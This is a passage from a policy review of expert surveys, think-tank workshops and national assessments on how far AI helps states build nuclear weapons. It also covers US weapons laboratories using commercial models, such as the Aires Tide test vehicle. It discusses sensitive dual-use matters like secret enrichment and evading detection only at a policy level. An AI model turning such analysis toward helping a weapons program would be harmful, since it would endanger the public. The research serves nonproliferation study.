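The respondents were most positive about using predictive AI for weapon design, but this requires test data that few governments have. They were less optimistic about AI for enrichment than He and Degtyarev, who reasoned from civilian factories with plenty of data.

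For all three types of weapon, respondents expected AI's greatest near-term effect to be on planning, operational support and information operations, such as spreading disinformation. A government could use AI for all of these without getting closer to a nuclear weapon, so the general finding that AI can speed up "many phases" of weapons development sounds stronger than the answers about making one.

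Other parts of the appendix are more alarming. The survey respondents expected only incremental gains from 3D printing and robotics, but Bajema and Zarka write that combining these with AI "could significantly reduce production barriers". They list lower staff costs and smaller production sites among the forces bringing AI into nuclear programs, yet their main text concludes that AI does not significantly reduce a program's overall cost or risk. They do not reconcile these passages, but the difference may be about timing, since the survey summary focuses on near-term effects and the other passages describe what could happen as technologies combine.

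### Efficiency and acceleration

Bajema and Zarka sum up AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility". AI may help a program design components, maintain equipment and manage supplies with less effort. In their view, it does not make a weapon possible for governments that could not have built one before, because the physical barriers remain.

However, a large enough gain in efficiency can let a state attempt a program it could not otherwise staff. Suppose a weapons program needs 800 engineers and a government can spare only 500. If AI lets 450 engineers do the same work, that government can now attempt the program. This would not help a country held back by a lack of fissile material, so the verdict is most convincing for states starting from little. It is less convincing for a state in Iran's position in May 2025, which was close to having the material but still had to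 do the weaponization.

The survey respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up actors who already have expertise and resources but does not bring weaker actors up to their level.

That can be true even if AI saves weaker states a lot of time. In an invented example, a strong state needs four years to build a weapon and a weak one needs twelve. If AI cuts both times by a quarter, the strong state needs three years and the weak one needs nine. The weak state still needs three times as long, but it saves three years while the strong state saves only one.

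Even if a strong state uses AI better, as the respondents would probably object, a weak state could save nearly as much time. If AI cuts a third from the strong state's schedule and only a tenth from the weak state's, the strong state saves 16 months and the weak one about 14. A government worried about how soon a neighbor could have a bomb would care about the months saved, whether or not AI had made the two states more equal.

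### Why intent matters as much as capability

A tool that makes nuclear weapons easier to build leads to a new nuclear state only if a government decides to build them. Bajema and Zarka argue that writing about AI and weapons, especially biological weapons, concentrates on capability and neglects this decision. As a result, they think, analysts exaggerate some dangers and overlook others, including nuclear ones.

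The reasoning can be written as a simple product:

chance of a new weapon = chance that a government tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Halving either factor halves the result, so a policy that makes governments less interested in a bomb can do as much good as one that makes the bomb harder to build.

Some of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed also complained that analysts expect too much originality from proliferators. They said that, historically, most terrorist groups and many governments have stuck to methods they know. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) make a related argument in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, an essay mainly about biological and chemical weapons. They want US officials to test worst-case scenarios against historical data before basing policy on them.

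Nuclear history offers good support for the argument about intent. Kemp found that most of the countries that developed centrifuges did not go on to build weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how language models choose in nuclear scenarios, includes proliferation scenarios about states that have had political incentives or the technical capacity for a nuclear program, such as Japan, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine, South Africa, Brazil and Iran. None of these seven has nuclear weapons today, and better AI would not by itself give Germany, for example, a reason to want them.

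The point about originality is weaker because a government could stay with an old design and still let its engineers use AI for calculations, software and repairs.

The two factors in the product may also affect each other. Opportunistic breakout, as Allison and Herzog describe it, depends on governments becoming more likely to try when they expect to succeed in secret. If so, AI could raise both factors at once, and an analyst who held intent fixed would underestimate its effect. Bajema and Zarka say that technology alone does not dictate a state's intent, which is consistent with technology having some influence.

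Intent can also change faster than capability, so low intent today is only partly reassuring. Within months, a war, a new leader or a broken alliance could lead a government to seek a bomb, whereas building an enrichment plant takes years. If a threshold state that doesn't currently want a weapon changed its mind, AI could shorten the time other countries would have to respond.

Bajema and Zarka note that national and global policies can reduce a state's intent to pursue nuclear weapons. Iran's case suggests that force does this unreliably. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), US and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into negotiating away its program have not succeeded so far. Iran's case is weak evidence about whether security guarantees and negotiated limits would do better,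 because they work differently from force.

### Who gains most, and what that means for threshold states

Bajema and Zarka are inconsistent about which states AI would help most. In the main text, they name states with strong expertise and resources, but in the appendix they write that AI would help new nuclear aspirants more than established powers. They also expect, in the appendix, that AI would be of limited use to states without classified data, which would include most new aspirants.

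The statements differ in scope, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The claim about well-resourced states also covers biological and chemical weapons, and it does not distinguish a country like the United States from one like South Korea, which has advanced industry but no nuclear weapons. The remark about classified data concerns design knowledge, so it may not apply to manufacturing or running a plant.

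Threshold states have expertise and resources, would be newcomers to nuclear weapons, and usually lack classified data on how such weapons perform. On Bajema and Zarka's account, AI should therefore help them considerably with ordinary engineering and with plants they already operate, but much less with designing a weapon.

How much closer AI brings a threshold state to a bomb depends on the work the state has left. In May 2025, AI would have been most useful to Iran for enrichment, where Iran had its own operating data, but that work was almost finished and most of the remaining time was for weaponization. South Korea has no enrichment plant and would have to build one or find another source of material. Help with engineering could save it more time, although it would start without operating data from its own plant.

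The study's findings imply that AI could save the most time for capable states that are still some way from having the nuclear material, rather than for those closest to a weapon. A state close to a weapon might still benefit if it obtained secret design data or accepted a crude weapon that needed less simulation. Bajema and Zarka do not analyze threshold states as a separate group or publish survey answers about them, so this is an inference from their other findings.

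### How much weight the answers can bear

The summary of the survey's nuclear answers is less than a page long and gives no percentages. Bajema and Zarka write instead that "most" respondents agreed with a statement, or that respondents saw a tool as a "modest" aid. On a question with 20 respondents, "most" could mean 11 people or 19. If those 20 were a random sample of all experts, 11 in favor would be consistent with true support from about a third to three-quarters of them. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

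The reported answers are also worded too loosely to show how much experts think AI would help. An expert who thinks AI would save a design team one week and one who thinks it would save three years can both agree that AI "can aid" design. Bajema and Zarka do not report estimates of time saved or of a program's chance of success, which a government would need in order to judge how serious the danger is.

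*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop on methods for estimating AI risks, describes expert elicitation as a formal way of turning judgments into probabilities and measuring their uncertainty. Bajema and Zarka's published results do not give probabilities or measure uncertainty, so they are better read as a structured summary of specialists' opinions than as a measurement of risk.

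Respondents answered different parts of the survey, so the people who doubted AI's value for enrichment may not be the same people who saw value in it for design. Some of the difference between tasks could come from who answered each part.

Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. American specialists know a great deal about building and maintaining sophisticated warheads, which could lead them to overestimate what a government needs for a crude first weapon. Specialists from Pakistan or India, whose countries started with fewer resources, might have given different answers about countries new to nuclear weapons.

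The respondents also needed to understand both AI and weapons, since a nuclear engineer could be right about how hard a part is to make but wrong about what an AI model can do to help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop whose participants worried that too few people know both AI development and the field in which it might cause harm. Bajema and Zarka's respondents included specialists in each subject, but the published summary does not say how many knew both.

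The researchers' own ideas may have shaped the questions. In *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (December 2024), Bajema argued that the focus on ChatGPT and similar systems oversimplified AI's role in weapons development, and turned to predictive tools. The survey results follow the same division between predictive and generative AI. The division is sensible, but it can make a general-purpose assistant look weak by comparing it with specialized tools on specialized tasks, when its main advantage is helping with many ordinary ones.

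Respondents answered by September 2025 at the latest, so they could not take account of the much more capable models of 2026. A survey about biological weapons shows how quickly such judgments can go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

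In that survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. Participants also gave dates for AI's progress, so the institute could show that those dates were too late. Nobody can check Bajema and Zarka's published findings this way, because "modest aid" has no date or quantity.

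A repeat survey could fix this by asking how many months AI would save a particular kind of state on a particular task. But respondents may become harder to find. Arnold and Mauroni report that the US government has eliminated or shrunk several offices that employ specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

### If AI begins to advance science

Bajema and Zarka considered the need for physical work and tacit knowledge a critical barrier for now, but said advances in AI and robotics could change their assessment. If leading AI models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, their role in weapons development "could expand dramatically". If models matched or exceeded human knowledge in every field, AI might "begin to advance science on its own" and reduce the tacit knowledge that weapons programs require. They also thought robots might let AI do more hands-on work.

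AI has since advanced mathematics a great deal. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

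Claude did this with some human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

An earlier result came closer to independent work. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It found a new lower bound, a smaller result in the same area, but did not prove the hypothesis.

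AI has largely met the condition of advancing science on its own in mathematics, but Bajema and Zarka also required models to match or exceed human knowledge in all fields. They expected such models to reduce the tacit knowledge that a weapons program needs. The mathematical results provide little evidence about this, because Claude could check its ideas by computation, while a weapons program has to test many of its ideas on real materials.

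Respondents who rated generative AI a modest aid had not seen models that could search for proofs for a day and a half with almost no guidance, so the survey answers about calculation, software and general design work most need updating. The condition about data still applies however well a model reasons, and the doubt about making sensitive parts remains.

An experiment in biology suggests that experts can overestimate how much AI helps with hands-on work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 5.2 percent of those with AI completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference small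 enough to be due to chance.

The median forecast for the group with AI had been 27 percent, and among virologists, who knew the work best, it had been 40 percent. Experts in biology thus underestimated AI on a written troubleshooting test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory.

The experiment gives some support to Bajema and Zarka's caution about practical skills, but it used older models and tested beginners in a different field. A government would assign trained technicians to its weapons program, and they might understand AI's advice well enough to use it, or might already know most of it.

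## What think tanks and expert workshops concluded

Think tanks have also collected experts' judgments by interviewing them or bringing them together for a day or two. The participants include former heads of weapons programs, arms-control officials and employees of AI companies. These think tanks mostly asked broader questions than Bajema and Zarka, who asked about particular tasks in weapons development, and the think tanks published only a little about states.

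### How much of each report is about new nuclear states

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They included Kim Budil, the director of the Livermore laboratory, Jill Hruby, who used to run the US nuclear weapons complex, and Scott Kemp, a historian of centrifuge programs. Some interviewees had ties to the study, including Ernest Moniz, who was NTI's chief executive, and Ray Rothrock, an investor who helped pay for it.

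The study lists a greater chance of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as one of three main risks. It spends one of its eight pages on risks on this one, and the other seven deal with threats to existing arsenals and new ways a nuclear war could start. None of the six questions that guided the interviews was about acquiring nuclear weapons. Four were about using them, one was about force structure and doctrine, and one was about which issues deserved more attention.

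Interviewees who raised proliferation without being asked about it presumably took it seriously. But Shaw and colleagues write only that "multiple interviewees" were concerned, which could mean three people or twenty. They add that the study is not a consensus document and does not reflect any single interviewee's views.

The Federation of American Scientists held its roundtable on AI and nuclear risk in Washington on 10 February 2026. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy attended, and two members of Congress gave their views. Participants discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age and how AI might reduce nuclear risks.

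Participants listed eight ways to use AI in nuclear systems. Seven concern running an existing arsenal, from early warning of an attack to sending orders to the forces. The eighth is research and development, such as simulating explosions and studying how warheads age. Both rely on large stores of data, which only established nuclear powers have.

Participants thought AI in research might be less risky than AI that advises leaders on whether to launch. They were worried about AI helping to cause a catastrophe in a crisis, so their comparison is weak evidence of whether AI-assisted research could help a new state get nuclear weapons. One of the federation's five policy options favors using AI to help verify agreements, but none deals directly with states seeking their first weapon.

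The Federation of American Scientists published *Converging Risks*, the last report of the same series, in May 2026. It draws on workshops with more than 300 people about biology, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military uses of AI. Its executive summary warns that AI may increase what malicious states and other actors can do. On nuclear matters, it mentions stability and sensitive military systems but not the spread of weapons to new states.

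RAND, an American research organization, ran five workshops with specialists in AI safety and in deterring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) used the discussions to draw up a research agenda in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*. They write that AI could enable "more-sophisticated or destabilizing" capabilities for states and other actors.

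That sentence covers four kinds of weapon and every kind of actor. "More-sophisticated" could refer to a country improving weapons it already has or, equally well, to a terrorist group with a new chemical agent. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable complained that debate becomes unproductive when people treat all risks from weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable. RAND's agenda lists questions to investigate, so it is better evidence of gaps in knowledge than of AI's effect on states.

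The American reports concentrate on protecting existing forces and on command and control, the systems through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons. Their readership may partly explain this. Shaw and colleagues address their recommendations to the US government, which they expect to spend $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion modernizing its nuclear forces over the coming decades. A short passage on proliferation in such a report does not mean the interviewees thought the risk was small.

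### Secret enrichment and warhead data

NTI's interviewees were mainly worried about nuclear material. Several feared that AI combined with advanced manufacturing would make it easier to obtain, especially by enriching uranium in secret. AI might make specialist and tacit knowledge of existing methods available to more people. It might also help researchers look for new methods by planning experiments and recognizing dead ends early. The interviewees feared this could lead to a small process with few signs for outsiders to detect. But they stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

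One interviewee pointed out that a large power reactor needs far more enrichment in a year than a single bomb needs. A plant much too small for a nuclear power industry could therefore supply a small arsenal. This is a good reason to worry about secret plants, but it was true long before AI and does not show how much easier AI would make building one.

Shaw and colleagues give no example of AI improving an enrichment process, and their page on proliferation has no footnotes. In 2023, He and Degtyarev raised the same possibility but found few applications that were ready. A new isotope separation method would need laboratory experiments and then a working plant, and both take time even if AI suggests the idea.

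Kemp found that nearly all states could already make a basic centrifuge. If he is right, another method of enrichment would add little to what most governments can do, although one that was harder to detect could still help them hide a program. Kemp was one of the interviewees, but the study doesn't attribute its remarks on enrichment to anyone, so readers cannot tell whether he agreed with the warning.

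The Federation of American Scientists report includes a more reassuring argument from Austin Long, that AI will do little to spread nuclear weapons without test data. This is Long's view rather than a finding of the roundtable. Long makes the argument in two paragraphs of an essay that participants received beforehand. The rest of the essay is about command and control, and Long cites no studies for the argument.

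Long's conclusion is broader than his argument. He reasons about warhead design, where newcomers lack test data, but concludes that AI will not do much for proliferation in general. He does not discuss enrichment or reprocessing, and a lack of warhead data is not evidence about whether AI could help with those.

NTI's interviewees and Long could both be right, because AI might do little to help a state with its first warhead but still help it build a smaller, better-hidden enrichment plant. Neither the interviewees' published remarks nor Long's essay covers ordinary engineering work.

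Some of the disagreement may be about AI rather than nuclear engineering. Federation of American Scientists staff divide opinion on AI's future into three camps:

- The **"mirage"** camp thinks AI is overhyped.
- The **"normal technology"** camp expects AI to be powerful but to spread unevenly through institutions that have to adapt to it.
- The **"autonomous power"** camp thinks today's systems may lead to much more capable ones that people struggle to control.

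Long expects AI to mostly benefit countries with data and money, which fits the second view. Allison and Herzog suggest that advanced systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, which is closer to the third. Two specialists could agree on every step of building a bomb and still disagree about AI's effect because they expect different capabilities from AI in 2030.

The NTI study offers better evidence that new tools can help detect weapons programs. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, used machine learning to search public trade data for risky nuclear dealings. They found twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual searches. The software helped identify 50 new leads in a set of more than 4 million records. The study doesn't report how many turned out to be smugglers.

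In 2013 North Korea released a propaganda video showing the inside of a building where it assembled missile launch vehicles. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute and his team noticed the unusual windows, made a 3D model of the building with free software, and searched satellite images until they found two plausible matches. Shaw and colleagues think AI could eventually automate parts of this work.

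Researchers have published successes at using AI to detect nuclear activity, but the think tanks and workshops have no comparable case of AI helping a government make nuclear material. This is partly because a government that used AI in a secret plant would not disclose it.

### The Asilomar conference

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Herzog works, asked about states more directly. *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026) is the agenda for a conference the center held on 8 and 9 April at Asilomar, California. The first question for the opening panel was what major risks AI had introduced "with respect to acquisition of nuclear weapons and possible use by state actors". The organizers also asked how the technical barriers had changed, requested examples, and included a separate question about terrorists and other non-state actors.

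More than 100 experts from universities, think tanks, governments, national laboratories and the AI industry took part. The program lists speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Livermore laboratory.

The main public result was a set of seven principles, published on 18 June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not specify how far the technical barriers have fallen or give examples. Its five authors adopted the principles as the conference's secretariat, based on the discussions, so the text does not show how many participants agreed with each principle.

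Four of the seven principles mention proliferation. The third calls for nuclear research that is more resistant to proliferation. The fourth calls on AI developers to assess new models before release and to recognize how they might "lower practical barriers" to using or spreading weapons. This risk is difficult to assess for state programs because a company usually does not know what a foreign government's engineers can already do without its model.

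The fifth principle from Berke and colleagues is that AI models used for monitoring need protection so that they do not help proliferators evade detection. A program that finds suspicious activity contains information about what inspectors look for and what they miss. If a government obtained a copy, the same tool could improve both detection and concealment. Allison and Herzog's formal model leaves out this danger because it assigns each tool to one side or the other.

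The sixth principle is that governments should both limit dangerous capabilities and try to reduce the incentives to acquire them. This is consistent with Bajema and Zarka's view that intent deserves as much attention as capability. The remaining principles are about protecting human survival, keeping decisions on nuclear use under human control, and preventing disinformation and attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

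In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain why they think such principles are urgent. They begin with two developments in the AI industry. On 7 April, Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Several other companies had also added restrictions, according to an industry safety report, because they could not rule out their models helping novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

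Neither development is about a state building a nuclear weapon. The first could matter indirectly if a government used such a model to steal another country's design data. The second concerns novices and other kinds of weapon. The phrase "could not rule out" describes a precaution rather than a measured ability.

Herzog and colleagues also argue that AI companies may be the first to notice new capabilities, but only weapons specialists can judge whether those capabilities are dangerous. They want a permanent forum where both groups decide which capabilities need limits. Such a forum is sensible even if AI turns out to help states very little, because someone would still have to establish that.

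The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies also publishes the *Nonproliferation Review*, which devoted a special issue in 2026 to AI and weapons of mass destruction. On its *AI* page, the center says Herzog's essay, *From Proliferation to Restraint*, is about how AI is "fundamentally reshaping the politics surrounding WMD". The essay's subtitle proposes "a process-based approach", which resembles the continuing Asilomar Process that the conference began. The center's summary presents the essay as a work about politics and restraint, rather than an estimate of how much engineering time AI could save. The center also describes the literature on AI and these weapons as "emerging".

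### Assessments from Europe, Russia, China and India

The oldest and boldest claim comes from the European Leadership Network's *The Fast and the Deadly* (2024), an essay Oliver Meier wrote for a German foreign ministry conference in June 2024. It argues that AI can speed up the development and manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, and that people who currently lack the knowledge to produce fissile materials or toxic substances can use AI to acquire such weapons capabilities. Meier considers the technology itself a proliferation concern because it is intangible and spreads easily.

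Bajema and Zarka take nearly the opposite view on nuclear weapons, summed up in their phrase "efficiency, not accessibility". Meier's claim is more plausible for toxic substances, since a small group may be able to make some of them with modest equipment. A government would still have to build and run a plant to produce fissile material.

*Artificial Intelligence, Non-proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review for a network of European think tanks, covering military AI, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear decision-making. Despite its title, the nuclear section is about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, not how a country might acquire them.

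Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, told the Russian state news agency Sputnik in September 2026 that AI could greatly simplify the making of weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons. His comments appeared in the Chinese-language article *专家：人工智能可简化大规模杀伤性武器的制造过程* (2026, "Expert: AI can simplify the process of making weapons of mass destruction").

The headline leaves out his main qualification, that AI can optimize traditional scientific and engineering research and testing but cannot replace them. His view on testing is close to Long's. As evidence, he mentioned Anthropic's reports that non-state organizations, and sometimes state ones, have used AI to develop or improve weapons, missiles and drones. Progress on drones is weak evidence about nuclear warheads, because engineers can test drones as often as they like.

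Chinese experts also worry that AI could "lower the threshold of proliferation", according to SIPRI (2026). This concern is listed alongside weaker deterrence, escalation, arms races, unclear accountability, collateral damage and nuclear use, and the phrase does not specify which countries would benefit or which part of the work would become easier. SIPRI also notes that Chinese experts have these concerns while China pursues military AI capabilities similar to those of the United States.

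Long's exception for China concerns China's own warheads. The Chinese experts may have been thinking of new nuclear states, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict.

Indian specialists have concentrated on deterrence and escalation. *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, a collection from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, includes a brief by Manpreet Sethi on AI and deterrence and another by Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat on how AI in nuclear systems could cause escalation. Neither brief assesses whether AI helps new states get the bomb. India already has nuclear weapons and two nuclear-armed neighbors, which would make escalation a natural priority.

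The table compares the sources that say something about states.

| Body | Date | Judgment on states | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Leadership Network | June 2024 | AI can speed up programs and help those who lack the knowledge to make fissile material | Conference essay |
| NTI (Shaw and colleagues) | November 2025 | AI could make secret enrichment easier, but a weapons program remains difficult | 32 interviews |
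| SIPRI, on Chinese experts | February 2026 | AI could lower the threshold of proliferation | Summary of experts' concerns |
| Federation of American Scientists | March 2026 | No finding by the roundtable; Long expects little change without test data, except perhaps in China | Roundtable of more than 60 people; Long's essay |
| RAND (Hersman and colleagues) | April 2026 | AI could enable more sophisticated or destabilizing capabilities | Five workshops |
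| Asilomar secretariat (Berke and colleagues) | June 2026 | AI may lower practical barriers; no estimate of how much | Conference of more than 100 people |
| Stefanovich, in Sputnik | September 2026 | AI greatly simplifies the work but cannot replace research or testing | Press comment citing Anthropic's reports |

### Citations and shared participants

The NTI study and the Federation of American Scientists' March report cite neither each other nor any other published work for their judgments about states. The NTI study has 20 footnotes, but none is on the page about proliferation. The federation's report has 19, and none cites research on whether AI would help a state build a bomb. Neither publication cites Allison and Herzog's model, which was published two months before the NTI study and six months before the federation's report.

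Academic writers cite earlier work, though some of it is commentary. Allison and Herzog write that language models may soon substitute for the skilled people a country needs to design and conceal a bomb. They cite four works together to support this, without specifying what evidence each one provides: Kaplow and Musto (2025), Meier's 2024 essay, Pan and Cheng's 2025 article, and Reinhold and Schörnig (2022).

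Meier asserts that AI can supply missing knowledge. Pan and Cheng warn mainly about non-state actors. Reinhold and Schörnig's work dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so it offers little evidence about what today's language models can do. Kaplow and Musto's chapter, in an Oxford collection on AI in society, is one of the few academic works on this subject. Allison and Herzog do not describe its argument separately or say that it tested AI's effect on a state program.

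The institutions also rely on many of the same people. Herzog helped write the formal model, the Asilomar principles and an essay in the special issue. Douglas Shaw, first author of the NTI study, also helped write the principles. The co-authors of Shaw's article in *Arms Control Today* include Herzog and William Potter, who also worked on the principles.

Rebecca Hersman, the first author of RAND's agenda, was on the opening panel at Asilomar a week before RAND published it. Four of NTI's 32 interviewees, James Acton, Dimitri Kusnezov, Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin, are also on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies program. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, paid for the federation's workshops, and one of the institute's staff moderated a panel at Asilomar.

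Few people know both subjects well, so some overlap is unavoidable, and it does not make anyone's judgment wrong. But it means that agreement among the reports is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose six equally uncertain estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5. The average of n such estimates is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.5)

independent ones. For six estimates, that comes to 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation among these experts, and most of them have not given a numerical estimate at all.

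The conference program does not list Long or Montgomery among the speakers, though either may have been in the audience. They are two of the specialists who most doubt that new technology will do much to spread nuclear weapons.

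## How weapons programs are known to use AI

Most of the assessments so far are predictions, but some public evidence now shows how weapons developers use AI. The American nuclear weapons laboratories have described how they use it, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported on groups that had used its Claude models to work on rockets, drones and other conventional weapons. Both accounts show which tasks weapons engineers give to AI, though neither describes a country building its first nuclear weapon.

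### Commercial AI on classified computers

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the three laboratories that develop American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. By early 2024, NNSA's simulation program had a plan to combine AI with its existing modeling tools, described in *AI National Defense Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and Doebling, 2024).

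The laboratories then began using general-purpose commercial models too. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that researchers at all three laboratories share. Venado moved to a classified network, and by August it was running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*, NNSA was using the machine to study how plutonium ages. That research helps keep old warheads in service, which a country without warheads doesn't need to do.

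OpenAI had released o3 to the public four months earlier, so the weapons laboratories and ordinary customers were using versions of the same model. The laboratories had better computers, could give the model secret data, and had different safeguards. Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the government licensed a commercial model with protections configured for national security work.

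He also argues that nobody can get a useful nuclear weapon design just by asking an AI model for one, because the laboratories' version runs on isolated classified computers and only the US government sees its answers. Those restrictions keep outsiders from using the laboratories' system, but they do not show what another government could do with a capable model and its own engineers.

Much of this work now belongs to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative launched in November 2025 to connect the government's supercomputers, AI tools and scientific data. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of its 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Among other things, the Energy Department wants AI to:

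- search its archive of weapons tests and classified experiments, along with older research that survives only on paper or film
- help schedule experiments and adjust them while they run
- make it easier for weapon designers to hand their work over to the people who produce the weapons
- look for signs of illicit nuclear activity in satellite images and other data

Herbert Lin of Stanford University, one of the specialists NTI interviewed, told the magazine that the archive no doubt holds interesting things nobody has found yet. If so, AI could make old tests more valuable to the few countries that carried them out.

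NNSA has also signed up other companies. In January 2026 it hired Amazon Web Services to connect Amazon's AI and cloud software to the laboratories' supercomputers. In June it announced a cloud system for secret nuclear weapons data, also with Amazon. In July it announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two more supercomputers for Los Alamos with NVIDIA's technology. In his *Remarks at SW21* (2026), a speech to a conference on strategic weapons, Williams said the agency would spend $600 million on AI this year, about an eighth of the $4.9 billion it has requested for producing plutonium cores next year.

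For 30 years NNSA was the world's most important customer for supercomputers, but Williams says that AI companies now invest far more than the government. He told a panel that the government "can no longer set the pace", FedScoop reported. The laboratories' advantage over other countries therefore comes more from what they can combine with AI than from the AI itself.

### A test vehicle in five months

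The best-documented result so far is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. It demonstrates a new way of working, and the laboratories don't plan to put it into production.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026. Sandia says this would normally take about two years. The engineers connected an AI model to their simulation programs and used it to work out the vehicles' internal structure and the placement of components such as sensors.

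Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's part of the project, explained the process in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. If an engineer wanted to hold the vehicle's payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, the AI would run simulations, compare the results and present several options. Engineers normally set up and compare such designs by hand, which takes a lot of time. The team then 3D-printed the largest version, which is 11 feet tall, in less than six days.

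According to Sandia's figures, the project was almost five times faster than normal. NNSA (2026) says it was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than "traditional manufacturing". The two comparisons may cover different parts of the work, since "traditional manufacturing" could refer mainly to making the vehicle rather than designing it.

The speed-up also depends on which step counts as the end of the project. In May, two months after the five-month period ended, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet. NNSA called both flights successful, and SIGNAL Media reports that the researchers recovered one of the vehicles. If the usual two years include a flight test like this, the project took seven to eight months, about a third of the normal time.

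That is still a large saving, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from AI. Turner says the laboratory can compare times and costs with its data on similar projects, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which let the team make seven sections of the vehicle at once. Aires Tide was also the flagship demonstration of a White House initiative, so it probably got more attention and faster decisions than an ordinary project.

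The task suited AI well because engineers understand heat and mechanical stress, have reliable programs for calculating both, and can check the calculations by testing a vehicle in a wind tunnel or dropping it from a balloon. AI did not have to predict how a nuclear explosion would behave.

Turner said one of the main challenges was getting the sites to communicate and share design files. The sites were government laboratories that already work together, and they were free to publicize the project. A secret program that kept its teams apart would probably have more trouble.

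### Which schedules have moved, and why

NNSA wants to speed up whole weapons programs as well as test vehicles. Williams says its Rapid Capabilities Team aims to field new weapons within five years instead of ten or more, and to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. For comparison, the agency began upgrading the B61-12 bomb in 2008, produced the first one in 2021 and finished the last in 2024.

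The table compares this goal with schedules that have already changed. The modeling figure comes from the ASC Newsletter, which covers NNSA's simulation program. The W93 is a new warhead due to enter production in the mid-2030s.

| Work | Change | Status | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aires Tide test vehicle | About two years to five months | Achieved, compared with Sandia's estimate | AI, supercomputers and 3D printing |
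| System-level modeling for the W93 | Six months to six weeks | Achieved | Partnership between the simulation program and the warhead team |
| First B61-13 bomb | Almost a year ahead of schedule | Achieved in May 2025 | Managers accepted more risk, and staff worked with urgency |
| Fielding a new weapon | Ten or more years to within five | Goal | AI, faster decisions and designs that are easier to produce |

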